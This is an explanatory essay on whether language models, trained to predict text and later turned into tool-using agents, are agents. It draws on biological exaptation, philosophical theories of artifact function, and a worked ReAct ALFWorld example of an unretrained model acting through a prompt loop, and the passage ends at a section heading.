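# When language models built to predict text are turned into agents: exaptation, changing function and the argument from design intent

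## Exaptation, language models and the appeal to what a system was built for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Companies first trained these networks to predict text, then turned them into chat assistants, then into coding agents that edit files and run commands, and later into agents for general office work. An agent here is a system that takes several actions through tools to complete a task, whether or not it has goals of its own. Biologists call it exaptation when an old feature is taken over for a new use, and historians of technology have borrowed the term.

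Exaptation bears on a common way of reasoning about AI, which infers what a system is or how it will behave from what its makers built it to do. One such argument is that a language model is not an agent because developers built it to predict text. Whether that follows depends partly on what happens to a thing's function when people start using it for something else, and philosophers who write about tools and other artifacts disagree about that.

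### Feathers, function and effect

In *Exaptation*, the palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word because biologists were using "adaptation" in two senses. For George Williams, a feature was an adaptation only if natural selection had built it for the job it now does. For Walter Bock, any feature that helps its bearer survive and reproduce was an adaptation, whatever its history. Darwin had discussed an example that fits only Bock's definition, the unfused sutures in the skulls of young mammals. These make birth easier and may even be necessary for it, but young birds and reptiles have them too, and they only have to get out of an egg. Darwin concluded that the sutures arose from the general laws of growth and that mammals later took advantage of them. Neither he nor Williams would have called the sutures an adaptation, but they had no other word for such a feature.

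Gould and Vrba kept "adaptation" for the historical sense and proposed "exaptation" for a useful feature that selection did not build for its present role. Some exaptations began as adaptations for a different role. Others, like the sutures, began as by-products that selection had not built for any role, which Gould and Vrba called nonaptations. They used "function" for what an adaptation does and "effect" for what an exaptation does.

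| Where the feature came from | Name of the feature | Name of what it does |
|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present use | adaptation | function |
| Selection built it for one use and it now serves another | exaptation | effect |
| Selection did not build it for any use, but it now serves one | exaptation (earlier a nonaptation) | effect |
| Selection did not build it for any use and it serves none | nonaptation | none |

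Their best-known illustration is the feather, for which they used a common scenario from the literature to show how the terms apply, without asserting that it was correct. *Archaeopteryx*, the earliest bird then known, had a full coat of feathers but a skeleton fit for only the simplest flight, so many authors suggested that feathers first evolved to keep an animal warm. Larger feathers along the arm may then have helped a small running predator catch insects, and only later did feathers serve for flight. In this scenario, the basic design of the feather is an adaptation for warmth and an exaptation for catching insects. The large arm feathers are an adaptation for catching insects and an exaptation for flight. The black heron of Africa puts its wings to a further use, standing in shallow water and spreading them into a canopy so that it can see the fish underneath.

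The changes a structure undergoes after it is co-opted matter as much as the co-option itself. Gould and Vrba wrote that a co-opted structure "will probably not arise perfected for its new effect". Once flight began to matter for survival, selection changed feathers in ways that made them better for flying. Gould and Vrba called such changes secondary adaptations, and thought that one could in principle distinguish them from the co-opted core of a feature. The amount of reshaping varies a great deal. The heron's wings look no different from those of related birds that do not fish this way. Its behaviour seems to have evolved instead, along with the nerve and muscle control behind it.

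Gould and Vrba mainly criticized biologists' habit of inferring a feature's origin from its present use. Female spotted hyenas have enlarged genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and clan members sniff them in a greeting ceremony. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, inferred from this use that the organs had evolved for it. Gould and Vrba suggested that the organs might instead be a by-product of high levels of male hormones in dominant females, and were only later used in the greeting. They conceded that the reverse order was also possible, but complained that the habit of inferring origin from use had kept anyone from considering the by-product explanation.

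The reasoning about AI goes in the opposite direction, from a system's known origin to a claim about its present nature or behaviour. Gould and Vrba said less about this, but they did discuss one case, the human brain. They wrote that selection undoubtedly built the brain for some complex set of functions, but that its intricate structure lets it work in an unlimited number of ways unrelated to the pressures that built it. If that is right, a full account of what selection favoured in our ancestors would still leave out most of what people now use their brains for.

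### The quarrel over the word

Many biologists think the term "exaptation" is unnecessary. The biologist Greg Mayer, in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), argued that most of evolution consists of the gradual modification of existing structures. Penguin flippers were once wings, wings were once the front legs of dinosaurs, and so on. If "exaptation" means that a later adaptation rests on an older structure, then every adaptation is an exaptation and the word distinguishes nothing. He preferred to speak of sequential adaptation. Penguin wing bones have become solid, robust, flattened and knife-edged, and each of these changes is an ordinary adaptation that improves diving. He thought it was a mistake to treat a flipper as a single unit, because it is a set of bones, muscles and behaviours with different histories.

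Mayer opposed Gould and Vrba's term "exaptation", but his own example of the kea shows that what they were describing still needs a name. The kea is a New Zealand parrot that forages widely on the ground and in vegetation, and it also cuts through the skin of live sheep with its hooked beak. Mayer allowed that this may well be flexible behaviour with the tools the bird already had. Secondary adaptation would begin only if selection started to change the beak, or some inborn part of the behaviour, because of the sheep. This is very nearly the distinction between co-option and reshaping.

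Larson, Stephens and colleagues (2013), in *Exapting Exaptation*, asked why biologists had mostly ignored the term while historians of technology had taken it up. Their count of evolutionary biology articles from 1993 to 2012 showed sporadic use until 1997 and then a decline relative to "adaptation". They blamed the lack of a formal definition. Most traits face several selective pressures at once, and the balance between those pressures shifts over time and from place to place, so nobody can say at what point a trait became exapted. In technology that point is often clear, because people know what a thing was for and someone decides to use it for something else. Engineers developed the magnetron to produce microwaves for radar, and others later used microwaves to heat food. Carnival performers in Trinidad made steel drums out of 55-gallon oil containers.

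Larson and colleagues therefore proposed, contrary to Gould and Vrba, that biologists should call every product of blind selection an adaptation and keep "exaptation" for unambiguous changes of function that come about only through intention. Selective breeding and much of technology would count as exaptation.

The practical objection mostly doesn't apply to language models. Developers keep dated versions of their models and announce new products, so an observer can often tell when a use began and whether anyone retrained the model for it, although companies disclose little about their training data. But the narrower definition would exclude cases in which users drift into a new use and the makers gradually follow, without any one decision that fixes the new purpose. The broad sense therefore works better here. In that sense, exaptation is the use of a feature for something other than what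 it was originally shaped for, whether deliberate or not. Secondary adaptation is any further shaping that makes the feature serve its new use better. Mayer's warning about unanalysed wholes also applies, because an AI product has parts with different histories. A change of use may involve the model's weights, the program around the model, the training data or only the purpose that the makers state.

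### How developers make a language model, and then an agent

"Language model" has two meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* that most people know the term as a name for assistants that hold conversations and act in the world. In its narrower technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, from the previous ones. Engineers call a model's adjustable numbers parameters or, loosely, weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, has 405 billion of them and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

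Pre-training sets these numbers. Developers gather an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, with books, academic papers and computer code added. The model receives the beginning of a text and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The token that actually comes next in the text serves as the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. A formula called the loss then measures how badly the model predicted:

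$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_T$ are the $T$ tokens of the training text, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ are all the tokens before it. $P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gave to the token that actually came next. Summing over every position and dividing by $T$ gives an average. The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, so the minus sign makes the loss zero or positive, and the loss grows as the probability of the true token shrinks.

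In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08. The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the text continues with "all", and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". Gradient descent adjusts all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the average loss. Training then moves to the next position, always using the true text so far rather than the model's own predictions, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

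The formula contains no term for truth, usefulness or the completion of a task. Developers use it anyway because predicting text well requires many other abilities. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper by researchers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of a text that begins with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. A model can continue the text accurately only if it has learned some way to multiply.

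Pre-training produces a base model. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. A base model continues an instruction as it would continue any other text. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, shows this by giving the same input to two versions of Ministral, a small model. The base version continued the text, and the version with further training answered it. A base model can still serve as a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant and let the model write the assistant's next lines. This leaves the weights unchanged, so in Gould and Vrba's terms it is exaptation without secondary adaptation, closer to the kea's beak than to the penguin's flipper.

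Post-training is the name for everything developers do to the weights after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, used roughly 13,000 demonstrations written by human annotators, according to Barolo. The loss hardly changes. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets it out, training maximises

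$$\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

on average over the example pairs, where $x$ is now the instruction, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $y_t$ and $y_{<t}$ are its token at position $t$ and the tokens before that. This is next-token prediction again, scored only on the response. Someone who describes a model as "trained to predict the next token" has therefore said something true of both the base model and the first version that follows instructions. The difference between them came from the choice of text.

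Later stages do change what the training rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several responses to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then makes the model more likely to produce responses that this network scores highly. Developers also reward the model for correct results on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* notes that training on such tasks can carry over into more complex, agentic behaviour. The model still produces one token at a time, but its score no longer depends on matching existing text. If turning a text predictor into an assistant counts as exaptation, then post-training is the secondary adaptation that follows it.

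An agent also needs a program around the model, called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this program for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program sends the model a prompt, and if the model's output includes a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool request. The main product is often the changed code on the user's machine, which the closing message only reports.

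### The argument from design intent

People who call a language model "only a text predictor", or "only a chat assistant", seldom spell out how they get from there to a conclusion about agency. A general version of the reasoning, the argument from design intent, looks like this:

1. The makers of system S built it to do F.
2. Acting as an agent is no part of doing F.
3. What its makers built a system to do settles what the system is, or how it will behave.
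4. Therefore S is not an agent, or will not behave like one.

If F is "predict text", the argument concerns a base model, or any later model that someone describes by its pre-training. If F is "hold conversations", it concerns a chat assistant that someone has since connected to tools. The form also covers later changes of use, such as when a company sells a coding agent for office work. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) mentions a closely related view, that a system trained on text alone cannot model how language is used to pursue goals.

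The conclusion contains two claims, and someone could accept one without the other. "S is not an agent" is a claim about what kind of thing S is, while "S will not behave like an agent" is a prediction. A philosopher might deny that a language model is an agent in any serious sense and still expect it to delete the wrong folder when it runs in an agent loop. For safety, the prediction usually matters more. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) reject the argument because functions can change. They observe that if such systems really were only next-token predictors, it would be hard to see why anyone should think them an existential threat.

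The phrase "built it to do F" is also ambiguous. It may refer to the training objective, meaning the quantity that the loss formula measures, or to the makers' purpose. For a base model the two differ. Marks and colleagues say that AI developers "don't ultimately want predictive models" and pre-train on prediction for what a model must learn in order to predict well. Jurafsky and Martin define a language model by word prediction and also describe large language models as designed for interaction with people. So "its makers built it to predict text" is true as a description of the objective but doubtful as a description of what the makers wanted. "Its makers built it to chat" is more naturally a claim about purpose, and for an assistant post-trained on dialogues it also fits much of the later training.

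The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that links design to nature or behaviour. In its strict form, this premise rules out exaptation, because it implies that a thing can never become or do anything its makers did not build it for. A softer form treats design as evidence. Training for F makes behaviour that serves F more likely and other behaviour less likely, so the conclusion holds only with some probability. A defender can also draw on Gould and Vrba and reply that a text predictor inside an agent loop is still a text predictor, and that its actions are an effect of the new use, not part of its function. This reply is strongest while nobody has altered the model for the new use. Once developers have trained it on the new task, the modifications count as adaptations in Gould and Vrba's terms, and adaptations have functions.

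## Three products whose use changed, and what theories of function say about them

Gould and Vrba hold that functions come from natural selection. Natural selection does not shape household products or language models, so a manufactured thing must acquire a new function in some other way, if it can at all. Philosophers of artifacts disagree about how this happens. Some hold that a new use is enough, while others hold that the makers have to adopt the use or even redesign the thing.

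### A wallpaper cleaner, a water displacer and a painkiller

In 1933 Kutol Products, a struggling soap company in Cincinnati, agreed to make wallpaper cleaner for a chain of grocery stores. The cleaner was a soft dough of flour, water and salt that took coal soot off the paper. Sales fell after the Second World War as households switched from coal to oil and gas heating. According to The Strong National Museum of Play, a teacher named Kay Zufall convinced her relative Joseph McVicker, who ran the company, to think of the dough as a toy. He began selling it to schools in 1956 under the name Play-Doh. Red, yellow and blue versions were on sale by 1957, and the Fun Factory, a small press that squeezes the dough into shapes, came out in 1960.

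The museum writes that McVicker reformulated the product, but Smithsonian magazine describes only minor changes. At some point the makers reduced the salt so the dough would dry out more slowly, but the mixture has otherwise mostly stayed the same. Their description of it changed completely, and Google Patents lists the 1965 patent under the title *Plastic modeling composition of a soft, pliable working consistency*, which does not mention wallpaper.

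WD-40 was also first made for a narrow trade. According to WD-40 Company's *Our History*, a staff of three set out in 1953 to make rust-prevention solvents and degreasers for the aerospace industry. The name stands for "water displacement, 40th formula", after the attempt that worked. The contractor Convair used the liquid to keep the skin of the Atlas missile from rusting, and some of its workers took cans home in their lunchboxes. WD-40 Company's president then tried packaging it in spray cans for home workshops, and shops in San Diego stocked it by 1958. Many people now use it as a lubricant. In 2008 the company published a list of 2,000 uses, which members of a fan club had helped to compile.

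Aspirin has kept its old use and gained another. Houkes and Vermaas (2009) note in *Produced to Use* that people take an occasional high dose to relieve pain and a lower daily dose to prevent blood clots, and that companies now make and market it for both purposes.

### The re-optimization argument

Grzankowski and colleagues use the first two products to argue against the view that language models are "just" next-token predictors. As an example of that view, they cite Murray Shanahan, who calls it an engineering fact that next-token prediction is what such a model does. They ask why someone who wants to reduce a model to its basic workings would stop at prediction. The model's inner workings are only a great deal of linear algebra, so one could equally well call it a number cruncher. Nobody is tempted to, and they think this is because developers optimized the model for prediction, which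 made it a next-token predictor as well as a device that multiplies numbers.

They argue that the same reasoning leads beyond prediction. They start from the common idea that a thing's function is what its designers made it to do, and add that functions can change. Play-Doh was at first a wallpaper cleaner that children happened to play with. It became a toy because the company started selling it as one and developed it for play, adding colours and moulds. If the company had kept refining the dough for cleaning, it would have remained a cleaner.

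WD-40 is a contrasting case. It lubricates well and people regularly use it for that, but Grzankowski and colleagues see no good evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it a better lubricant. They conclude that it is "just a water displacer". On this view, a new use changes what a thing is only if it is followed by re-optimization, meaning changes that make the thing better at that use.

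They argue that language models are like Play-Doh. Developers use post-training to make the models better at answering questions, giving advice and making jokes. Anyone who agrees that optimizing for prediction turned a number cruncher into a predictor should also agree that optimizing for good answers made it more than a predictor.

This is a strong reply to someone who calls a model "just a predictor", because that person needs a reason why the first stage of training settles what a model is and the later stages do not. But the argument gives a model only the functions that developers trained it for, so a base model that people merely prompt into a new role gains no new function. The argument also applies more clearly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which changes the score itself, than to supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the prediction loss and changes only the text. If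 the loss formula determines the function, a fine-tuned model is still a predictor, though a predictor of good answers. If the developers' reason for choosing the text determines it, the model is an answerer. But then the developers' reasons should count in pre-training too, where prediction was only a means to a capable model.

In the same paper, Grzankowski and colleagues also imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so prediction alone cannot explain why the first is good at answering questions about 1970s pitchers and bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They compare the "just prediction" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. That view ran into trouble partly because some genetic elements spread by copying themselves while disrupting the genome that contains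 them, a conflict that biologists miss if they look only at genes. They argue that understanding a language model similarly requires looking beyond single tokens to the network of associations among tokens that the model has learned.

The example shows that "it predicts the next token" explains little about any particular model. This is true even if the two systems predict different texts and good prediction requires learning such associations, as a defender of "just prediction" could answer. This second argument also applies to base models, which learn these associations in pre-training.

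The re-optimization criterion is harder to apply than the two examples suggest, because it doesn't specify what has to change or by how much. Play-Doh's recipe hardly changed, and much of the development went into colours and accessories. If accessories count, WD-40's makers did something similar in 2015, when they brought out a can with a flexible straw for hard-to-reach hinges and rollers. But when they wanted a specialized lubricant in 2011, they sold a separate silicone product and left the original unchanged, which fits the verdict of Grzankowski and colleagues.

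Aspirin is a harder case because the active substance is the same in both uses, and people adjusted just the dose and how often to take it. Under a strict reading of the criterion, aspirin is only a painkiller, even though companies also make and market it to prevent clots. A similar difficulty arises when developers rewrite the program around a model without changing its weights.

### Whose intentions count

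Theories that derive functions from intentions support the argument from design intent less than it might seem, because many of them let users as well as makers confer functions. Karen Neander held that when a person selects an artifact for an effect, it immediately has that function, without needing a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* illustrates her view with a hammer and a shoe. Someone who designs a hammer gives it the function of striking hard blows, and someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel the same function. On this view, a cyclist who sprays WD-40 on a chain to lubricate it has given that WD-40 a new function, whatever the company intended.

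Objects acquire functions very easily this way. If the heel breaks while someone is hammering with a shoe, most people would say that the person had misused a shoe, not that a hammer had malfunctioned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that intention theories have trouble distinguishing what a thing is properly for from what people merely do with it, because an intention lies behind both.

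Lynne Rudder Baker's theory is stricter. Juvshik, in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts*, quotes her as holding that an artifact's proper function depends on "the intentions of its designer and/or producer". She adds that the artifact has this function essentially, so it could not lose the function and remain the same thing. On this view, a user's intentions cannot change an artifact's proper function. But a product's function need not depend on what its first maker intended, because each new batch has its own producer. The people who made Play-Doh after 1956 meant it as a toy, whatever the inventor of the dough had intended in 1933. WD-40 Company likewise means its product to lubricate, judging by what it publishes. It describes WD-40 as a blend of lubricants and lists as a myth the belief that it is not really a lubricant.

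Amie Thomasson argues that a thing belongs to an artifact kind, such as chair or spoon, only if it results from a largely successful intention to make something of that kind. The maker's idea of the kind must also largely match that of any earlier makers. Someone with no earlier makers to match can start a new kind. McVicker could do so by setting out to make modelling dough, but a child who plays with wallpaper cleaner has not made anything new. Hilary Kornblith objected that when people no longer use a type of artifact for the purpose its maker intended, the users' idea of it seems to determine what kind of thing it is.

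So on Neander's theory, users can set a product's function just as designers can. Baker's and Thomasson's theories give makers more say than users, but they don't give the original makers more say than later ones. Anyone who appeals to a product's first purpose therefore needs a further reason to discount later makers.

A maker's intentions can also include reasons for making a thing that don't determine its function. Juvshik imagines building a chair to calm down after a quarrel. The chair is for sitting on, even though calming down was the reason for building it. Houkes and Vermaas similarly observe that a company may produce phones to enlarge its market share, but nobody would classify the phones as market-share enlargers. An account of why a company made something can therefore be true without telling us what the thing is for.

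### What keeps a product in production

Ruth Millikan derives functions from a history of copying. If an item exists because earlier items of its sort had a certain effect, that effect is its direct proper function. The item may never produce the effect itself. Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, repeats her example of sperm, whose function is to fertilise eggs although most never do. The theory also makes sense of malfunction. A can opener that cannot open cans fails to do what kept people making can openers.

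Millikan added derived proper functions to cover the first example of a new design, which has no predecessors. Suppose a chameleon enters surroundings of an unusual green and turns a shade that no chameleon has been before. The new colour is still for hiding the animal, because it comes from a mechanism whose function is to hide the animal by changing its colour. Millikan treats human intentions as mechanisms of this sort. If someone sets out to make a can opener, the result is for opening cans even if its design is novel and it doesn't work. The maker's intention therefore matters most at the beginning, when there are no earlier copies.

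Aspirin is an easy case for this theory. Companies make tablets today partly because earlier tablets relieved pain and partly because they prevented clots, so aspirin has both functions.

WD-40 is a better test because Millikan's theory and the re-optimization criterion can lead to different conclusions about it. The formula is more than sixty years old, according to the company, which keeps making new cans because people keep buying them. Suppose many buyers want a lubricant and come back because the last can worked as one. Lubrication is then part of the reason new cans exist, so on Millikan's theory it is a direct proper function of WD-40, alongside displacing water. In that case, the verdict of Grzankowski and colleagues is wrong even if they are right that nobody has improved the product as a lubricant. To find out whether buyers behave this way, we would need to know how much of the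 demand each use accounts for, which a list of 2,000 uses doesn't show.

They could defend their verdict by requiring selection as well as continued production, as Millikan and others do. Selection means that some variants do better than others because of an effect they have, and a company that never tries a second formula has not selected among formulas. But this requirement can deny a function to a biological trait that seems to have one. Philip Kitcher described moths with a wing pattern that natural selection once favoured as camouflage. A few moths with better patterns appeared recently, but something unrelated to the patterns, perhaps an insecticide, killed them. The old pattern survived by accident, yet it still seems to be for camouflage. Peter Godfrey-Smith kept the requirement and accepted that if traits persist mostly through inertia, many claims about their functions are false.

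Anyone who makes this argument about lubrication must also make it about water displacement, since the company does not seem to have reworked the formula for that purpose either. Selection also happens in the market, even if nobody at the company chooses between formulas. According to the company's history, WD-40 had many imitators by 1983, and shoppers select among products when they prefer it to a rival.

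Capraru argues that functions come in degrees, because an effect can explain more or less of why a thing exists. A smartphone has the function of playing music, but to a lesser degree than it has the function of helping people communicate. WD-40 would then have the function of lubricating to the extent that lubrication keeps it in production.

Play-Doh raises the question of how a product loses a function. Kutol made its dough for about twenty years because it cleaned wallpaper, and without those years there would be no Play-Doh. If a product's whole history counts, Play-Doh is still for cleaning wallpaper. Biologists face the same problem with ostrich wings, which exist partly because the wings of distant ancestors were good for flying. Godfrey-Smith, whose theory concerns biology, counts only selection in the recent past. If the theory is applied to products, the dough lost its cleaning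 function some time after the company had started making it only for play, while aspirin is still a painkiller because people still buy it for pain. Language models are closer to aspirin, since developers still begin each new model by training it to predict text.

### What a part does in a larger system

Millikan's theory explains why a thing exists. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that scientists mostly use functions to explain something else, namely how a larger system can do what it does. To explain how an assembly line turns out a product, one describes what each worker and machine can do and how the tasks fit together. The function of each is whatever it contributes in that explanation. In general, an item $x$ has the function of doing $\phi$ in a system $s$, relative to an analysis $A$ of the system's capacity to do $\psi$, when two conditions hold:

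- $x$ is capable of doing $\phi$ in $s$;
- $A$ adequately explains the capacity of $s$ to do $\psi$, in part by appealing to the capacity of $x$ to do $\phi$.

Suppose the system is a bicycle and the capacity to explain is its smooth running. If the explanation cites WD-40 reducing friction at the pivots, then lubrication is the function of WD-40 in that bicycle, regardless of what the chemists wanted in 1953 or why people buy the product. Likewise, preventing clots is the function of aspirin in the body of someone who takes it for that purpose.

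This simple definition leaves no room for malfunction, because an item that cannot do $\phi$ does not have the function of doing $\phi$. It also seems to allow too many functions. The heart contributes a throbbing sound to the noises of the circulatory system, but making that sound is hardly its function. Cummins replied that an analysis is worth giving to the extent that the parts do simpler and different things from the whole and depend on a complicated organization to produce the result. Explaining one noise by other noises meets these criteria poorly. In a footnote he also allowed that standard use may confer a function, so that a block of wood someone regularly uses as a doorstop has the function of holding the door open. But he thought that scientists who study brains or organisms have no use for this way of speaking.

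Beth Preston combines the two approaches, arguing that artifacts have both proper functions in Millikan's direct sense and "system functions" in Cummins's sense. A plate's proper function is to hold food, but it works equally well as a saucer under a potted plant, which is a system function. On this account, lubrication is certainly a system function of WD-40, and the only open question is whether it has also become a proper function. Preston's system functions are close to what Gould and Vrba called effects, but she counts them as functions in their own right.

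Preston leaves out Millikan's derived functions because she does not want individual intentions to establish what an artifact is for. She argues that intentions are products of a culture. For example, only people who live with both plates and potted plants can intend to put a plate under a plant. One difficulty with her account is that a prototype that doesn't work has no function. Another is that people make some objects for purposes the objects could never serve. Doctors used beaked masks against the plague for generations, and although the masks gave no protection, it is natural to say that protection was their function.

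### Use plans and proper use

Houkes and Vermaas put the actions of designers and users first and define functions through them. Their basic notion is the use plan, a series of actions with an object that leads to a goal. The plan for a coffee maker includes pouring in water and filling the filter. They call their account the ICE theory, after its three elements of intention, causal role and evolution, where evolution means the passing on of plans from person to person. It gives conditions under which someone is justified in ascribing to an object $x$ a capacity to do $\Phi$ as its function, relative to a use plan $p$ and a body of evidence $A$:

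- **I:** the person believes that $x$ has the capacity to do $\Phi$, and that $p$ achieves its goal partly because of this capacity.
- **C:** the person can justify these beliefs on the basis of $A$.
- **E:** the person has passed on $p$ and vouched for these beliefs to others, or has received $p$ along with testimony that its designer holds them.

A private whim fails the third condition, and a plan that nobody can justify fails the second. The theory still allows for failure, because it requires a justified belief in a capacity, and such a belief can be false.

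The word "designer" covers more people here than usual. *Designing is the Construction of Use Plans* (Houkes 2008) describes designing as working out a use plan and communicating it, with or without making a new object. Gardeners who discovered that beer keeps slugs away from vegetables and told other gardeners therefore count as the designers of that use of beer. The makers of a product can also change the plan without changing the material. Spencer Silver tried to develop a strong glue but got a very weak one, and another designer later worked out a plan for using it to hold removable notes.

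Houkes and Vermaas use a separate notion, proper use, to explain why some uses have more authority than others. A use is rational if its plan works, and proper if the plan has become socially established, usually because recognized designers worked it out and passed it on. A use can therefore be rational without being proper. Houkes's example is frying an egg on the bonnet of a car in Death Valley, which counts as using the car, though by an unusual plan. Whether a use is proper also affects who is to blame when something goes wrong. A driver who puts leaded fuel into a car with a catalytic converter has used it incorrectly if the manufacturer explained that the plan had changed. If the driver had no way of knowing this, someone else is to blame.

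By this standard, lubrication is a proper use of WD-40. WD-40 Company's *What does WD-40® Multi-Use Product contain?* calls the product a light lubricant and recommends it for the pivot points of bicycles. This recommendation is a use plan from recognized designers, and it needs no change to the formula. Aspirin has two established use plans, with different goals and doses.

The theories have different criteria for function, so they also give different dates for when Kutol's dough acquired play or modelling as a function. According to Smithsonian magazine, Zufall had read an article about modelling with wallpaper cleaner, so she was not the first to think of it.

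| Theory | When the dough acquired the function |
|---|---|
| Neander | When someone first chose the cleaner for modelling, before Zufall did |
| Houkes and Vermaas | When someone first passed on a justified plan for modelling with it, at the latest in the article |
| Cummins | Whenever its softness helped to explain what a particular class of children could make |
| Baker | When McVicker's company produced it as a toy |
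| Millikan | With the first batch made for play (derived function), and later because earlier cans had succeeded as toys (direct function) |
| Preston | In the classroom as a system function, and later, as toy sales kept it in production, as a proper function |
| Grzankowski and colleagues | As the company developed and sold it for play, from 1956 on |

### What a thing is for and what kind of thing it is

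Words like "toy", "lubricant" and "painkiller" name kinds of things by their function, which makes it easy to confuse a thing's function with its kind. Grzankowski and colleagues move from function to kind when they treat WD-40's development as settling what it is. Baker links the two explicitly, holding that an artifact's proper function determines what it most fundamentally is.

Juvshik argues that this is a mistake. On the view he opposes, every kind of artifact has some function that all of its members share and nothing else has. Ordinary kinds do not fit this view, since chairs and stools both seat one person, and clocks and watches both tell the time. Some philosophers respond by defining functions so narrowly that each belongs to one kind, but then the real kinds are things like the Eames desk chair of 1957, and "chair" is not one of them.

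A weaker condition would require only that all members of a kind share a function, even if other things have it too. Juvshik challenges this with Paul Bloom's example of a boat whose maker never means it to go into the water. It still seems to be a boat. Simon Evnine replies that it has the function of carrying people over water simply because it is a boat, and that the maker's wish to put it on show is a second, individual function that conflicts with the first. Juvshik objects that if someone launched the boat, the maker could fairly protest that this is not what it is for. He thinks makers decide what kind of thing they are making by a range of intended features, of which function is only one. For an A-frame cottage, for example, the steep roof matters most.

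Houkes and Vermaas link an artifact's kind more closely to its use, but they let the kind vary. In their view, production determines whether something is an artifact, and use plans determine which kind of artifact it is. The same aspirin tablet is a painkiller under one use plan and a blood thinner under another. Toothpaste becomes filler when someone uses it to fill a crack in a wall. To limit such changes, they allow proper use to take priority, so that a screwdriver does not become a paint-can opener each time someone opens a can with it.

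The argument from design intent therefore needs two steps to conclude that a system is not an agent, though people usually treat them as one. The first goes from what the makers wanted to what the system is for, and the second goes from what it is for to what kind of thing it is. Someone can accept the first and reject the second. "Language model" is arguably more like "A-frame cottage" than "painkiller", because it describes how the thing works rather than what it is for. A model could then acquire new functions and still be a language model, so its being one would not be evidence about what else it is for. Neither step helps predict behaviour, just as WD-40 frees a stiff hinge equally well if its only function is to displace water.

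## A text predictor that acts without being retrained

Among language models, the closest parallel to WD-40 is a base model connected to tools without further training. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) did this with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They left its weights unchanged and steered it only through the text they gave it to continue.

### One household task, line by line

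One of their tests was ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1", and the game replies with a description of what happened. In one game the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The program that connects a model to the game is very short. Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published a version for GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Applied to the knife game, it works like this:

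1. The program assembles a prompt. A one-sentence instruction comes first, followed by two complete worked examples of the same type of task. In one of them, a player finds a lettuce, washes it in the sink and puts it on the dining table. Then come a description of the new kitchen, the task and a ">" sign, which precedes every command in the examples.
2. The model continues the text. Its first line begins with "think:" and sets out a plan to find a knife, clean it in the sink and put it on a countertop. The program cuts the model off at the end of the line.
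3. The program passes the line to the game. A line that begins with "think:" changes nothing in the house, and the program answers it with "OK."
4. The program adds the line, the answer and another ">" to the prompt, and sends the whole text back to the model.
5. After a second thought, which lists places where a knife might be, the model writes "go to cabinet 1". This time the game moves the player and replies that the cabinet holds a bowl. The program adds this reply to the text as well.
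6. The cycle repeats until the game ends or the model has written 49 lines.

PaLM-540B finished the task in 21 lines, five of which were thoughts. It went through the cabinets and drawers in order, without opening the closed ones, and found a knife on the second countertop. It then took the knife to the sink, cleaned it and put it on the first countertop.

The cut-off in step 2 matters because the worked examples contain the game's replies as well as the player's commands. Without it, the model would probably write the next reply too, and make up what was in the cabinet. The model has no separate channel for commands, so a line counts as an action only because the program passes it to the game.

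Yao and colleagues describe the setup in the notation of reinforcement learning. An agent has a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives the probability of each action $a_t$ at step $t$. The context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is the sequence of observations and actions so far. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ to $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so a thought is an action that changes only the context. Nobody has to train this policy, because the text predictor already supplies it. If the line $a_t$ consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and $e$ stands for the instruction and worked examples, then

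$$\pi(a_t \mid c_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_\theta(w_k \mid e, c_t, w_{<k})$$

Here $P_\theta$ is the same function that pre-training adjusted to predict existing text. In ALFWorld, the program took the most probable token each time.

Yao and colleagues also tried a version called Act, which used the same worked examples with the thoughts deleted. In the knife game, the model found the knife and then tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game returned a message that nothing had happened, and the model got stuck repeating the same few commands.

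### What PaLM-540B achieved

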